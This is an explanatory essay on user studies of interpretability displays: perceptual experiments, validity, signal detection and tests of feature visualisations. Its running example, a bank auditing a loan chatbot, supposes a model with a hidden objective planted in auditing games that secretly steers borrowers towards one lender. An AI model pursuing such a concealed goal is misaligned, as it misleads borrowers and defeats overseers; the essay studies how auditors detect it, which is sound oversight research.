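# Testing interpretability tools with human overseers: controlled perceptual tasks and realistic tasks

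## Displays of a model's internals and what a user study must show

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Developers design a model's training process, but they do not write the rules that the trained model follows and mostly do not know what those rules are. An interpretability tool is software that computes something about a model's internal workings and displays it, for example as a heatmap, a list or a graph. One hope is that these tools will help overseers, the people who judge whether a model or its output is acceptable and act if it is not.

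Whether a tool helps an overseer depends on the person as well as the software, so researchers run user studies, but they disagree about which kind. Some prefer short perceptual judgements with a known answer, modelled on graphical perception experiments in visualisation research, which measure how accurately people read quantities off a chart. Others think that only realistic work with a tool can show whether it is useful. A third group thinks neither choice makes sense until someone has written down the decision the tool is meant to improve.

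### The displays

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the current methods to different questions. Researchers who asked why a model made a particular decision developed attribution methods, which produce saliency heatmaps. Researchers who asked how a model solves a whole class of problems studied the network's internal parts, and their work led to feature visualisations, lists of features and graphs of influence.

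A saliency heatmap colours the parts of an input (the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt) by how much they matter to the output. In the simplest version, the software measures this for each pixel by computing how fast the output score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that shows what one part of a network responds to. Software creates it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to maximise that part's activity.

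Some displays list features instead of single neurons because many neurons are active for several unrelated kinds of content, called polysemanticity, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity *x* as a weighted sum of directions, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights *f* are zero for any given text. Each direction *d* is an SAE feature and tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content. The list shows the features with the largest weights, each with a short label that a person or another model has written based on the passages where the feature is most active.

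A graph of influence shows such features, or other components, as points joined by lines. The software estimates how much each earlier component contributed to the activity of each later one, for example by switching the earlier one off and measuring the change, and keeps only the larger contributions.

All of this can go wrong before any overseer looks at the screen. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. A label on a feature list comes from the second step, so it is a hypothesis, but a display can put it next to a precise-looking bar without showing whether anyone has tested it.

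### What overseers do with them

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In one of their examples, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding in head scans. A radiologist may correct the report on a single patient, while a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and may eventually retrain the model.

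An overseer in either position has to detect a fault, diagnose it, and decide whether to intervene, but the two need different information from a display. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the scan, where there is no brain, may be enough for the radiologist to distrust that one reading. The designer needs to know whether the model generally relies on scanner markings, because fixing that requires a different and much more expensive remedy.

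A display is useful only if overseers have time to read it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked domain experts to check an AI system's grading of student answers. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer, so a display that took ten minutes to study would have been useless to them. Many still tried to check every answer in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

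A display also supplies only part of what an overseer needs. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. An interpretability tool mainly affects access to knowledge. If an overseer has no authority to stop a system, even a perfect display will not reduce harm, and researchers who measured only harm would wrongly blame the display.

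### One panel, two studies

Suppose a bank wants to let customers ask a language model about home loans. An overseer at the bank must first judge whether the model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that it learned in training and that its answers do not reveal. The bank worries that the model steers borrowers towards one lender. The overseer asks the model questions, and a panel beside each answer lists the ten SAE features that were most active while the model produced it. Each feature has a label, such as "mortgage terms", "reassurance", "lender names" or "advertising copy", and a bar showing its strength.

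Researchers could test the panel by showing it to 200 volunteers for a few seconds at a time and asking which of two features is more active. Half the volunteers would see bars and the other half would see shades of grey. The software stores the true values, so every response is either right or wrong, and a volunteer can complete a hundred trials in 15 minutes. This is a controlled perceptual task, meaning a short, fixed judgement with a known answer, in which only the display varies.

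The other way is a one-day audit. A professional auditor spends a working day examining the model with the panel, then writes a verdict on whether the model has a hidden objective. Other auditors do the same without the panel. The researchers need to know the truth to score the verdicts, so they train the objective into the model themselves, as the organisers of auditing games do. This is a realistic task, meaning that its goal, material, users and conditions resemble those of the intended use.

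If bars beat shades of grey by eight percentage points in the two-feature study, the display format almost certainly caused the difference. But nobody in the study judged a model, so a bank that bought the panel because of this result would not know whether it helps reveal hidden objectives. The audit tests this directly, but an auditor who reaches the right verdict may have done so by talking to the model and hardly looking at the panel. There will also be few auditors, because each must do a day of skilled work.

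### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers usually classify such studies using terms from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They trace the need for interpretability to what they call incompleteness, meaning that some requirements cannot be written down fully enough to test. Safety is one of their examples, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A hidden objective also fits the description well, because the bank cannot try every question that a borrower might ask.

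In Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, experts do either the exact task of the application or a shorter, partial version of it, and researchers measure the end result, such as how many errors the experts find. Doshi-Velez and Kim also use a baseline of how well explanations from other people help with the same task. The bank would then compare auditors using the panel with auditors using a colleague's notes on the model, and it would not be enough for the panel's users to do better than an auditor with no help.

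Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on simplified tasks, which allows studies with larger groups of laypeople. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. For example, a volunteer at the bank might look at the panel and a borrower's question, then predict whether the model will recommend the suspect lender. In counterfactual simulation, people see the explanation, input and output, and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output.

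Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures a formal property as a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as how few features the SAE needs to reconstruct the model's activations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property, but they also allow it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical.

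The one-day audit is application-grounded, or nearly so. The two-feature study is harder to classify. It looks human-grounded because real people do a simple task, but Doshi-Velez and Kim require the simpler task to "maintain the essence of the target application", and comparing two bars preserves little of an audit. Even forward simulation is closer, because volunteers answer a question about the model, while in the two-feature study they answer only about what is on the screen.

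Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how results at one level bear on another. They proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then extract the underlying factors that make tasks alike. Every cell would need its own application-grounded study, so the table would be expensive to fill, and such studies were scarce. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reported that researchers in that field rarely did them because they take a lot of time and each covers only one application.

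In the meantime, Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at some of the factors: the time available, the user's expertise, what is incomplete in the problem, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model in general. The last factor matters for the bank because the panel describes a single answer, whereas a hidden objective is a property of the model across all its answers. An overseer who reads every panel without error still has to draw a conclusion about the model from a handful of answers, and the two-feature study does not include that step.

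### Four kinds of validity

Besides the levels, which describe what participants do, experimenters use types of validity to classify the ways a study can mislead. Validity concerns the inferences people draw from the results.

Internal validity is the degree to which the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. For example, a study might give only the auditors with the panel a morning's training on how to use it, during which the instructor describes several hidden objectives that other models have had. If those auditors then do better than the auditors without the panel, the instructor's examples may have caused the entire difference.

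Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support the claim that there is any difference. Suppose three of four auditors with the panel reach the right verdict, and one of four without it does. This is weak evidence that the panel helps. If the panel had no effect and the same four auditors would have succeeded either way, randomly dividing the eight into two groups of four would still put at least three of the successful ones in the panel group 17 times out of 70, or about 24% of the time. Similarly, a tie among eight auditors would not prove that the panel is useless.

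Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. The two-feature study lacks construct validity if its score is reported as "understanding of the model", because the score measures how well people compare lengths or shades. Suppose the feature labeled "advertising copy" is in fact active for any text that contains a company name. A volunteer who correctly reports that this feature is the more active of the two scores a point but comes away with a false belief about the model.

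*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) defines external validity as whether a result also holds for other people, tasks and situations. The bank's auditors might find the planted preference for one lender every time because the researchers trained it into a small model over a weekend and it left a strong trace in a few features. An objective that arose unplanned during the training of a much larger model might be spread across hundreds of weak features. The audit's result would then be accurate for the small model but a poor guide to whether auditors could find the objective in the larger one.

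### Two meanings of ecological validity

A fifth term, ecological validity, comes up constantly in arguments about realistic tasks. It currently means the degree to which a study's conditions resemble those of actual use. By that standard, the one-day audit has high ecological validity and the two-feature study has very little. Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers who use the term seldom say which features of a study they mean or how they judged the resemblance, so anyone can object that almost any experiment lacks ecological validity.

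The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity", used it much more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue and the property it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot perceive age directly and has to rely on cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the person's actual age. Its correlation with the observer's guess is called cue utilisation, and the match between the guess and the actual age is called achievement. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of a cue in an environment, not of an experiment, though an experiment can misrepresent it.

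In the panel, for example, the hidden objective takes the place of age, and the strength of the "advertising copy" feature is one of the cues. Suppose that 10 in 100 loan models have a hidden objective, and that the feature is strongly active in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 harmless models. The correlation between feature and objective is then about 0.41, so the cue is informative but far from decisive.

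Brunswik worried that experimenters distort such correlations without noticing. He pointed to studies of learning in which a rat always found food behind the black door and never behind the white one, so door colour predicted food perfectly. Hardly any cue outside a laboratory is that reliable. Planting an objective can distort the correlation in the same way. If the feature is strongly active in every model the researchers have tampered with and in no other, its correlation with the objective is 1. An auditor who learned in that study to trust the feature completely would afterwards accuse 26 of every hundred real models, 18 of them wrongly.

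A study can therefore fit one of the two meanings without fitting the other. An audit may take place in a real office, with a professional auditor and a full day's work, and still use cues that are more or less reliable than they are in practice. A short laboratory task could use panels that the researchers had sampled from deployed models, so that its cues would be about as reliable as the ones overseers meet.

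Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers first define the set of situations to which they want to generalise, and then sample situations from it as they would sample people from a population. *Keep it real*, an article on experimental control in neuroscience, recounts his view that psychologists kept a double standard by sampling their subjects with care but picking their stimuli by hand. Holleman and colleagues' criticism rests mostly on the same point, since "real life" does not name a set of situations from which anyone could draw a sample. An example of a set that could be sampled is "answers to borrowers' questions by the models that banks are considering this year". Representative design is hard to apply to hidden objectives because nobody has a list of the models that have them. Without such a list, the true correlation between any feature and an objective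 remains a guess.

### McGrath's trade-off

The social psychologist Joseph McGrath argued that no single study is good in every respect, and *Evaluating Information Visualizations* (Carpendale, 2008) applies his argument to research on displays. McGrath says that researchers want precision, realism and generalisability. Precision is how definite one can be about the measurements and the control of other factors. Realism is how closely the setting resembles the one in which people will use the result, and generalisability is how far the result applies to other people and perhaps other situations. Each method favours one or two of these, often at the expense of the rest.

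The bank audit shows why. If the auditors can keep their own hours, phone colleagues and use any other software, the audit is more realistic, but the researchers can't tell what the panel contributed. Forbidding all that makes the panel's effect easier to isolate, but the auditors are then no longer working as they normally do. To generalise, the researchers would want auditors from many banks and a wide range of models, and an ordinary budget would then pay for an hour with each auditor instead of a day.

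In McGrath's terms, the two-feature study is a judgment study, in which researchers try to make the setting irrelevant by keeping it neutral. The audit, with its planted objective, comes closest to an experimental simulation, the category that includes driving simulators. Carpendale warns that a neutral setting can itself determine the result. She cites an experiment by Reilly and Inkpen on a technique that helps people stay oriented as they switch from a subway map to a street map. For the same tasks, the technique helped considerably in a noisy, distracting setting but little in a quiet one, so testing only in the quiet setting would have given the researchers reason to drop a useful display.

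McGrath's argument concerns what a study can maximise, and researchers can often still improve a weak study on all three counts with more participants, more models and random assignment. A careless audit therefore can't be excused on the ground that realistic studies are always imprecise. The argument does imply that a single design can't settle the matter. Carpendale concludes that researchers should use a variety of methods, and the evaluation group in Langer and colleagues' seminar likewise recommends comparing interfaces and combining quantitative and qualitative analysis. A study that does well on McGrath's scheme can still have poor construct validity, because researchers can measure the wrong thing precisely, in a realistic setting, or with a very large sample.

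## The case for controlled perceptual tasks in visualisation research

Researchers who favour studies like the two-feature study argue that overseers have to read a visualisation correctly before they can reason from it. Such a study looks weak beside the audit because nobody in it judges a model, but it tests that first step. Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, point out that a visualisation has to pass through the human perceptual system before anyone can analyse its data. An overseer who misreads the panel will reason from false premises, and skill at the later steps won't necessarily correct them.

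Realistic studies also make it hard to tell why someone failed. An auditor who doesn't find the hidden objective may have misread the bars, trusted a wrong label, asked the wrong questions or run out of time. A task that only involves reading the bars rules out most of those explanations, so a failure on it suggests a problem with the display.

William Playfair, who pioneered statistical graphs in the 1780s, drew England's exports to and imports from the East Indies as two curves, so that the vertical gap between them was the balance of trade. Cleveland and McGill (1984) observed in *Graphical Perception* that people misjudge this gap because they tend to see the shortest distance between the curves instead of the vertical one. The balance against England rose and fell rapidly around 1760, but this peak goes almost unnoticed on Playfair's chart. It became obvious when Cleveland and McGill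 plotted the balance as its own curve. A study in which economists used the original chart to write about trade policy might have found that they did badly, but it probably wouldn't have shown why.

### Cleveland and McGill's experiments

Cleveland and McGill were statisticians at Bell Laboratories who thought graph design relied too much on rules of thumb. They listed ten elementary perceptual tasks, the basic judgements people make to read quantities from a graph, and proposed ranking them from most to least accurate. Visualisation researchers now call the corresponding graphical properties visual encodings.

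| Rank | What the reader judges | Where it occurs | In the 1984 experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position along a common scale | Bars with a shared baseline, dot charts | Yes |
| 2 | Position along identical scales that are not aligned | Separate panels with the same axis | No |
| 3 | Length, direction, angle | Segments of stacked bars, slopes, pie slices | Length and angle |
| 4 | Area | Bubbles | No |
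| 5 | Volume, curvature | Drawings of solid objects | No |
| 6 | Shading, colour saturation | Shaded maps | No |

Part of the order came from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensations relate to physical quantities. Perceived size *p* grows roughly as a power of actual size *a*, so *p* = *ka*^α. The exponent α is close to 1 for lengths, so a bar twice as long looks about twice as long. The exponent tends to be smaller for areas. If it is 0.8, for example, a circle with four times the area of another would look only about three times as large.

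The first experiment compared position with length. Cleveland and McGill gave 55 people a packet of 50 bar charts, some with side-by-side bars and some with stacked bars. Dots marked two bars or segments on each chart. Participants said which of the two was smaller and then estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Cleveland and McGill told them to make a quick visual judgement without measuring.

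The experiment used five types of chart. In three of them the marked items stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In the other two the marked segments sat above the baseline, so people had to compare lengths. Everyone judged the same ten pairs of values, with true percentages from 18 to 83, in all five types. When the segments were in different bars, Cleveland and McGill made sure that neither the tops nor the bottoms lined up, so that participants couldn't compare positions instead. They also left out most of the tick marks to stop people from reading off two numbers and dividing.

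They scored each answer as

log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8).

If the true percentage is 40 and someone answers 46, the error is 6 and the score is log₂(6 + 1/8), or about 2.6. An error of 12 scores about 3.6, so one additional unit means roughly double the error. The 1/8 is added because zero has no logarithm, and it gives a perfect answer a score of −3. The score is the same whether the person guessed too high or too low, so Cleveland and McGill analysed bias separately. They found that people tended to underestimate when judging lengths and angles in the middle of the range.

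After excluding four people who had not followed the instructions, they found that average errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times those for position. Undoing the logarithm gives typical errors of about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. The gap was wider for errors of more than about 16 points, which occurred in 136 of the 2,550 judgements and were 5.3 times as common with length as with position.

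The second experiment compared position with angle. Fifty-four people, most of whom had also been in the other experiment, saw ten sets of five numbers, each as a pie chart and as a bar chart. They estimated the four smaller values in each set as percentages of the largest. Errors were about twice as large with the pie charts as with the bar charts, and the average error was smaller with the pie charts for only 3 of the 40 ratios.

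These results support the top half of the table much better than the bottom. Cleveland and McGill would certainly advise the bank to use bars rather than shades of grey, but neither of their experiments involved shading. *An experiment in graphical perception* reports a later experiment that covered six judgements, again without shading. It found that position was the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area.

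Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between participants in technical jobs and participants without technical experience, most of whom were housewives. If reading a display does not depend on expertise, inexpensive volunteers can stand in for scarce auditors. However, the finding covers only the estimation of ratios, so it does not support replacing auditors with volunteers in tasks that require knowing what a feature label means.

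### The replication on Mechanical Turk

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the position and length experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. They gave up control over screens, lighting and viewing distance, and hoped for results more typical of the displays people use. They imitated the original charts closely and added pie charts and bubble charts in the same format. About 50 people judged each of the 70 charts, at 5 cents per judgement.

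The five original chart types kept the same order. Length judgements were somewhat more accurate than in 1984, but still significantly less accurate than position judgements. Angle and area judgements were also significantly less accurate than position judgements, and area was the worse of the two. Psychophysical theory suggested that angle would be worse than length, but the data did not show this. The advantage of position is therefore well supported, but the order of the other judgements is less certain.

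Heer and Bostock also tested chart height and gridline spacing, which dashboard designers have to choose. People read charts 40 pixels tall less accurately than taller ones, but on a scale from 0 to 100 there was little benefit beyond 80 pixels. They concluded that gridlines should be at least 8 pixels apart. All their experiments together cost $367.77, and they estimated that laboratory studies of the same size would have cost $2,190. At such prices, the makers of an interpretability tool could test every version of a panel before asking an auditor to spend a day using one.

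Heer and Bostock's cheap data had two problems. In a pilot without a qualifying test, more than 10% of the responses were unusable, which they attributed more to confusion than to cheating. They also could not measure speed accurately, because the recorded time included page loading and inattention. The median response took 42 seconds for a task they thought would take a few seconds in a laboratory. This is a serious limitation for testing oversight displays, because overseers may have little time. The graders in Faas and colleagues' study had less than 15 seconds per answer.

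### Forced choice and just-noticeable differences

Heer and Bostock's participants also had to say which marked item was smaller, and they got this wrong in only 14 of 3,481 responses. Researchers can't use a question that almost everyone answers correctly to tell which format is better. The two-feature study would have the same problem if one feature were always much more active than the other.

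Vision scientists have developed methods to keep such questions informative. In *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research*, Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues (2020) organise these methods around four choices: the task, how the stimulus changes from trial to trial, how the viewer responds, and what the researchers measure. One common response format is two-alternative forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one of two options even when unsure. Guessing gives 50% correct on average, so researchers know what score to expect from a useless display. Interpretability researchers have used forced choice to test feature visualisations.

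Forced choice works best near the limit of what people can see. Researchers measure this limit as the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people detect with a chosen reliability, often 75%. They can find it with a staircase procedure. Suppose a volunteer sees two bars on the bank's panel and picks the longer one. The software makes the next pair more similar after a correct answer and less similar after a wrong one, until the difference settles around a level that the volunteer can only just detect. The bank could then report how large a difference in feature strength must be for people to see it in a given format, which is more useful to a designer than knowing that one format performed better than another.

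Just-noticeable differences often follow Weber's law. For length, this means that the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the length itself (*d* = *kx*). Cleveland and McGill used this law to improve on plain bars by adding a frame around each one. Two bars of 90 and 92 millimetres that do not share a baseline differ by about 2%, so someone who needs a 5% difference will not see which is longer. If each bar sits inside a 100-millimetre frame, the empty parts are 10 and 8 millimetres long and differ by 20%, which the same person will see easily.

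Something similar seems to hold for correlation, the strength of the relationship between two quantities in a scatterplot. Rensink and Baldridge, whose work Elliott and colleagues describe, used a staircase in which people chose the more strongly correlated of two scatterplots. The just-noticeable differences followed Weber's law, except that the relevant magnitude was roughly the distance from a perfect correlation, 1 − *r*. With a constant of 0.2, a viewer would need a difference of about 0.14 at a correlation of 0.3, but only 0.04 at a correlation of 0.8. Researchers can use such a law to make predictions for scatterplots that nobody has tested. Abdul-Rahman, Borgo and colleagues (2019) are more cautious in *Juxtaposing Controlled Empirical Studies in Visualization with Topic Developments in Psychology*, describing only signals that the perception of correlation may be related to Weber's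 law.

### Sensitivity and the habit of saying yes

In many perceptual tasks the viewer says whether something is there. For instance, volunteers might see the panel for two seconds and say whether "advertising copy" was among the features. Their answers depend on what they saw and also on how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate (how often people say yes when the feature is there) and the false alarm rate (how often they say yes when it is not), and combines them into a sensitivity index:

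*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A volunteer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has *z*(0.80) = 0.84 and *z*(0.20) = −0.84, so *d*′ is about 1.7. A volunteer who is guessing has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so *d*′ is zero.

A second volunteer, with 95% hits and 50% false alarms, has a *d*′ of about 1.6, almost the same as the first. Yet if half the panels contain the feature, she is right 72.5% of the time and the first volunteer 80%. She looks like a worse reader by percent correct, but the main difference is that she says yes more readily. Comparing two displays can cause the same confusion. If the designers turn the bars bright red, hits may go up only because people say yes more often. In its standard form, *d*′ assumes that the viewer's evidence follows normal curves with the same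 spread whether or not the feature is there. If that is false, *d*′ can also change with how readily the viewer says yes.

### What the results allow researchers to claim

These designs are attractive because they support causal claims. In the 1984 experiments, the same people judged the same values in random order, and mainly the format changed. Differences between people or data therefore could not explain why people judged position more accurately than length. The control was still imperfect, because the marked bars in the three position formats were 0, 2.8 and 5.6 centimetres apart, and errors grew with the distance. Cleveland and McGill concluded that their theory needed revising, because "position along a common scale" covered tasks of differing difficulty.

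Cleveland and McGill also acknowledged that, strictly speaking, their results held only for the types of graph in the experiments. They had no proof that the results would carry over to graphs read outside an experiment, though they thought it plausible. One worry was that people who know someone is recording their answers try harder than they would with a chart in a newspaper, and do mental arithmetic instead of simply looking. They asked for quick judgements partly to prevent this.

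Quadri and Rosen, who surveyed perception studies in visualisation from 1980 onwards, are more worried. They found that most experiments cover few encodings, tasks and dataset sizes, and that most findings have never been replicated. When two studies with different data and slightly different tasks disagree, it is hard to tell what a designer should do. Elliott and colleagues go further, writing that early work in graphical perception, including Cleveland and McGill's, often cannot be replicated. That seems too harsh for the advantage of position over length, which Heer and Bostock reproduced on uncontrolled screens 26 years later, but it is a fair warning about findings that rest on a single experiment.

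So even if bars did best in the two-feature study, the bank would not know whether they help anyone find hidden objectives. It can learn more from a failure. If volunteers with plenty of time could not tell a strongly active feature from a weak one, the bank would have good reason to redesign the panel before paying for any audits. The need for a redesign depends largely on the size of the errors, though, because an auditor who only needs to know which features are present can tolerate large errors in judging their strength.

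### Rankings of averages and individual readers

Cleveland and McGill's ranking describes an average reader, but the bank may employ only three or four overseers. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022) asked how well the average describes individuals. They showed each participant 20 true percentages as bar charts, pie charts, stacked bars and bubbles, and repeated every combination 15 times, for a total of 1,200 judgements per person. Of the 200 people who started, 118 finished. The researchers excluded 9 of them for repeated extreme errors, which left 130,800 judgements from 109 people. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's accuracy with each type of chart.

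On average, bars were again best, by about 2 percentage points. But the standard deviation between people was also about 2 points, so replacing one participant with another changes the expected error about as much as replacing bars with pies. Under the model, an estimated 20 to 25% of people do better with some other chart than with bars. Only about 22% share the full average order of bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble, though that is still the most common of the 24 possible orders. If all the orders were equally likely, each would have about 4%.

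A defender of controlled tasks can point out that Davis and colleagues used one to find all this. They needed many repetitions to distinguish a person who is reliably bad with stacked bars from one who had a few bad trials, and no one could repeat a one-day audit 15 times with the same auditor. The average is also still a sensible guide for choosing one format for a large audience, since bars are best for at least three quarters of people.

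The objection is stronger against the smaller differences. Pies, stacked bars and bubbles differed by less than 1 point on average, and Davis and colleagues conclude that designers should look at the size of a difference in percentage points rather than at rankings. They advise using bars if an extra 2 points of precision matter, and otherwise expecting the type of chart to make little difference. A bank with four overseers could also test those four. However, the 109 participants had all completed 1,200 trials, taking 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, and people willing to do that may not be typical.

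### Whether precision is the right goal

Bertini, Correll and Franconeri (2020), in *Why Shouldn't All Charts Be Scatter Plots?*, object that precision in reading single values may be the wrong goal. If it were the only goal, designers would have little reason to use anything but position along a scale, which people read more precisely than nearly any other encoding. Overseers seldom need such precision. An auditor needs to notice that "advertising copy" is active at all in an answer about repayment periods, or that it recurs across answers. She doesn't need to know whether it is 40% or 46% as active as "mortgage terms".

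Cleveland and McGill accepted that a table is better than a graph if the only aim is to convey exact numbers, and said that the power of a graph lies in showing patterns. They assumed that formats people read more accurately also make patterns easier to see, and supported this with redrawn charts. In one, the order of five similar pie slices is hard to make out, but it becomes clear when the same values appear on a dot chart. These examples are convincing, but their experiments measured only how accurately people estimated ratios, and did not test whether the more accurate formats also make patterns easier to see.

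One of Cleveland and McGill's own examples suggests that a loss of precision can bring out a pattern. On a map that shades states by murder rate, neighbouring states merge into regions, partly because readers can't tell similar shades apart. Cleveland and McGill argued that the pattern is unreliable, since New England stands out as a cluster while the deep South, which deserves to stand out as much, does not. They preferred to put a small framed bar on each state. But when they wanted regions to show up on that map too, one of their methods was to shrink the frames until small differences disappeared. So precision can conflict with the visibility of patterns, and later experiments have cast doubt on whether their ranking holds when the task changes.

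Controlled tasks can measure things other than precision. Quadri and Rosen sort the literature by eleven low-level tasks, which include finding anomalies, spotting clusters and judging correlations as well as retrieving values. Elliott and colleagues describe visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors while the researchers vary the number of items. If volunteers took 1.2 seconds to find an out-of-place feature among 10 and 1.7 seconds among 20, each extra feature would add 50 milliseconds. With a format that made the target pop out, extra features would add almost no time. Visual search is still a controlled perceptual task, but it is much closer to what the auditor does with the panel than the two-feature study is.

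Whoever runs a search-time experiment has already assumed that auditors mainly need to find one odd feature. They might instead need to compare panels across fifty answers, or to remember what they saw the day before. Search times can't tell the bank which of these matters most, so it would have to watch auditors at work to find out.

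## Controlled tasks applied to displays of model internals

In the graphical perception experiments, the right answer was a property of the chart. Interpretability researchers also use short trials with known answers, but they ask about the model, for example which of two images will activate a given unit. Participants then have to infer something from the display, as an overseer would. But they can often answer correctly without the display, using what they already know about photographs or film reviews, so how useful a display appears depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

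### What a unit in an image network responds to

Many researchers use feature visualisations to study image networks, while others suspect that the constraints that make the images look tidy shape them too much. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested feature visualisations on Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies images. Participants saw nine images that activate one unit most and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were feature visualisations in some trials and photographs from a standard dataset in others.

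In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with feature visualisations.

Feature visualisation looks successful when compared with guessing, but its error rate was 18%, more than double the 8% for the photographs that Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. Anyone can find such photographs by running the network on a dataset and sorting the results, without the optimisation that a synthetic image requires. The bank could make the same comparison for its panel by testing the feature labels against a plain list of the passages where each feature is most active.

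A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between participants who knew about CNNs and those who did not. As with Cleveland and McGill's ratio judgements, this may not hold for tasks that demand more than matching pictures. The number of reference images mattered more. Scores rose from 73% with one photograph to 91% with the full set of 18, and from about 64% with one feature visualisation to 72% with all 18.

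One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. That is a good answer for most overseers, but it doesn't address the special advantage that supporters claim for feature visualisation, which is separating what causes a unit's activity from what merely accompanies it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it will mostly show whole dogs' faces, so a participant could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to faces and still pick the right photograph nearly every time.

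Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the unit's activity most and the other with the square placed where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy would still activate the unit strongly. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers did the task in each of five conditions: with feature visualisations, with photographs, with a mixture of both, with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and with no reference images.

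Workers shown feature visualisations were right about 67% of the time, and workers shown any of the other displays scored 66 to 67%. Workers without reference images scored 60%. People can evidently do better than chance by assuming that the main object in a photograph matters, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%. The displays added about 7 percentage points, but comparing them only with guessing would have put the gain at about 17. The workers do not seem to have been careless, since the two lead researchers took the same test and did only slightly better.

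### Larger networks and less extreme images

All these tests used images from the extremes of a unit's activity, to make the task as easy as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) first used this easy version to test whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. The study compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), some of them trained on 400 million images instead of one million. More than 1,900 workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

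People scored about 80% on each of the nine networks when they had photographs as references. They scored slightly lower on the newest networks than on Inception V1, which was almost a decade old. Photographs again helped more than feature visualisations for every network.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but drew the test images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with feature visualisations. Units that people had understood well in the easier version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one. Activity tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so as far as the researchers could tell, the result was not caused by units responding to one thing at the extreme and another just below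 it.

This is a problem for the bank because its feature labels also come from extreme activations. The tenth feature on the panel may be well below its own maximum, and at that level the label "advertising copy" might not describe what activates it. SAE features in a language model may not behave like units in an image network, so the bank could test this with the same forced-choice task, using passages that only moderately activate the feature.

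### Naming a feature and knowing what it does

Researchers tested whether people can recognise a common theme in the components of topic models before they ran such tests on image networks. Topic models sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each with its own most probable words. In the word-intrusion test from *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed people five probable words from one topic and one word improbable in that topic, in random order, and asked them to find the word that did not belong. If the six words are "loan", "interest", "deposit", "lender", "repayment" and "goalkeeper", almost everyone will find the intruder. If the topic has no recognisable theme, people guess, and are right one time in six. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better did not reliably have more coherent topics, and sometimes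 had less coherent ones.

The same test would work for the panel, with five passages that activate a feature and one that does not. It measures whether the feature has a theme that people can see. It does not use the label, so a feature with a wrong label could still pass.

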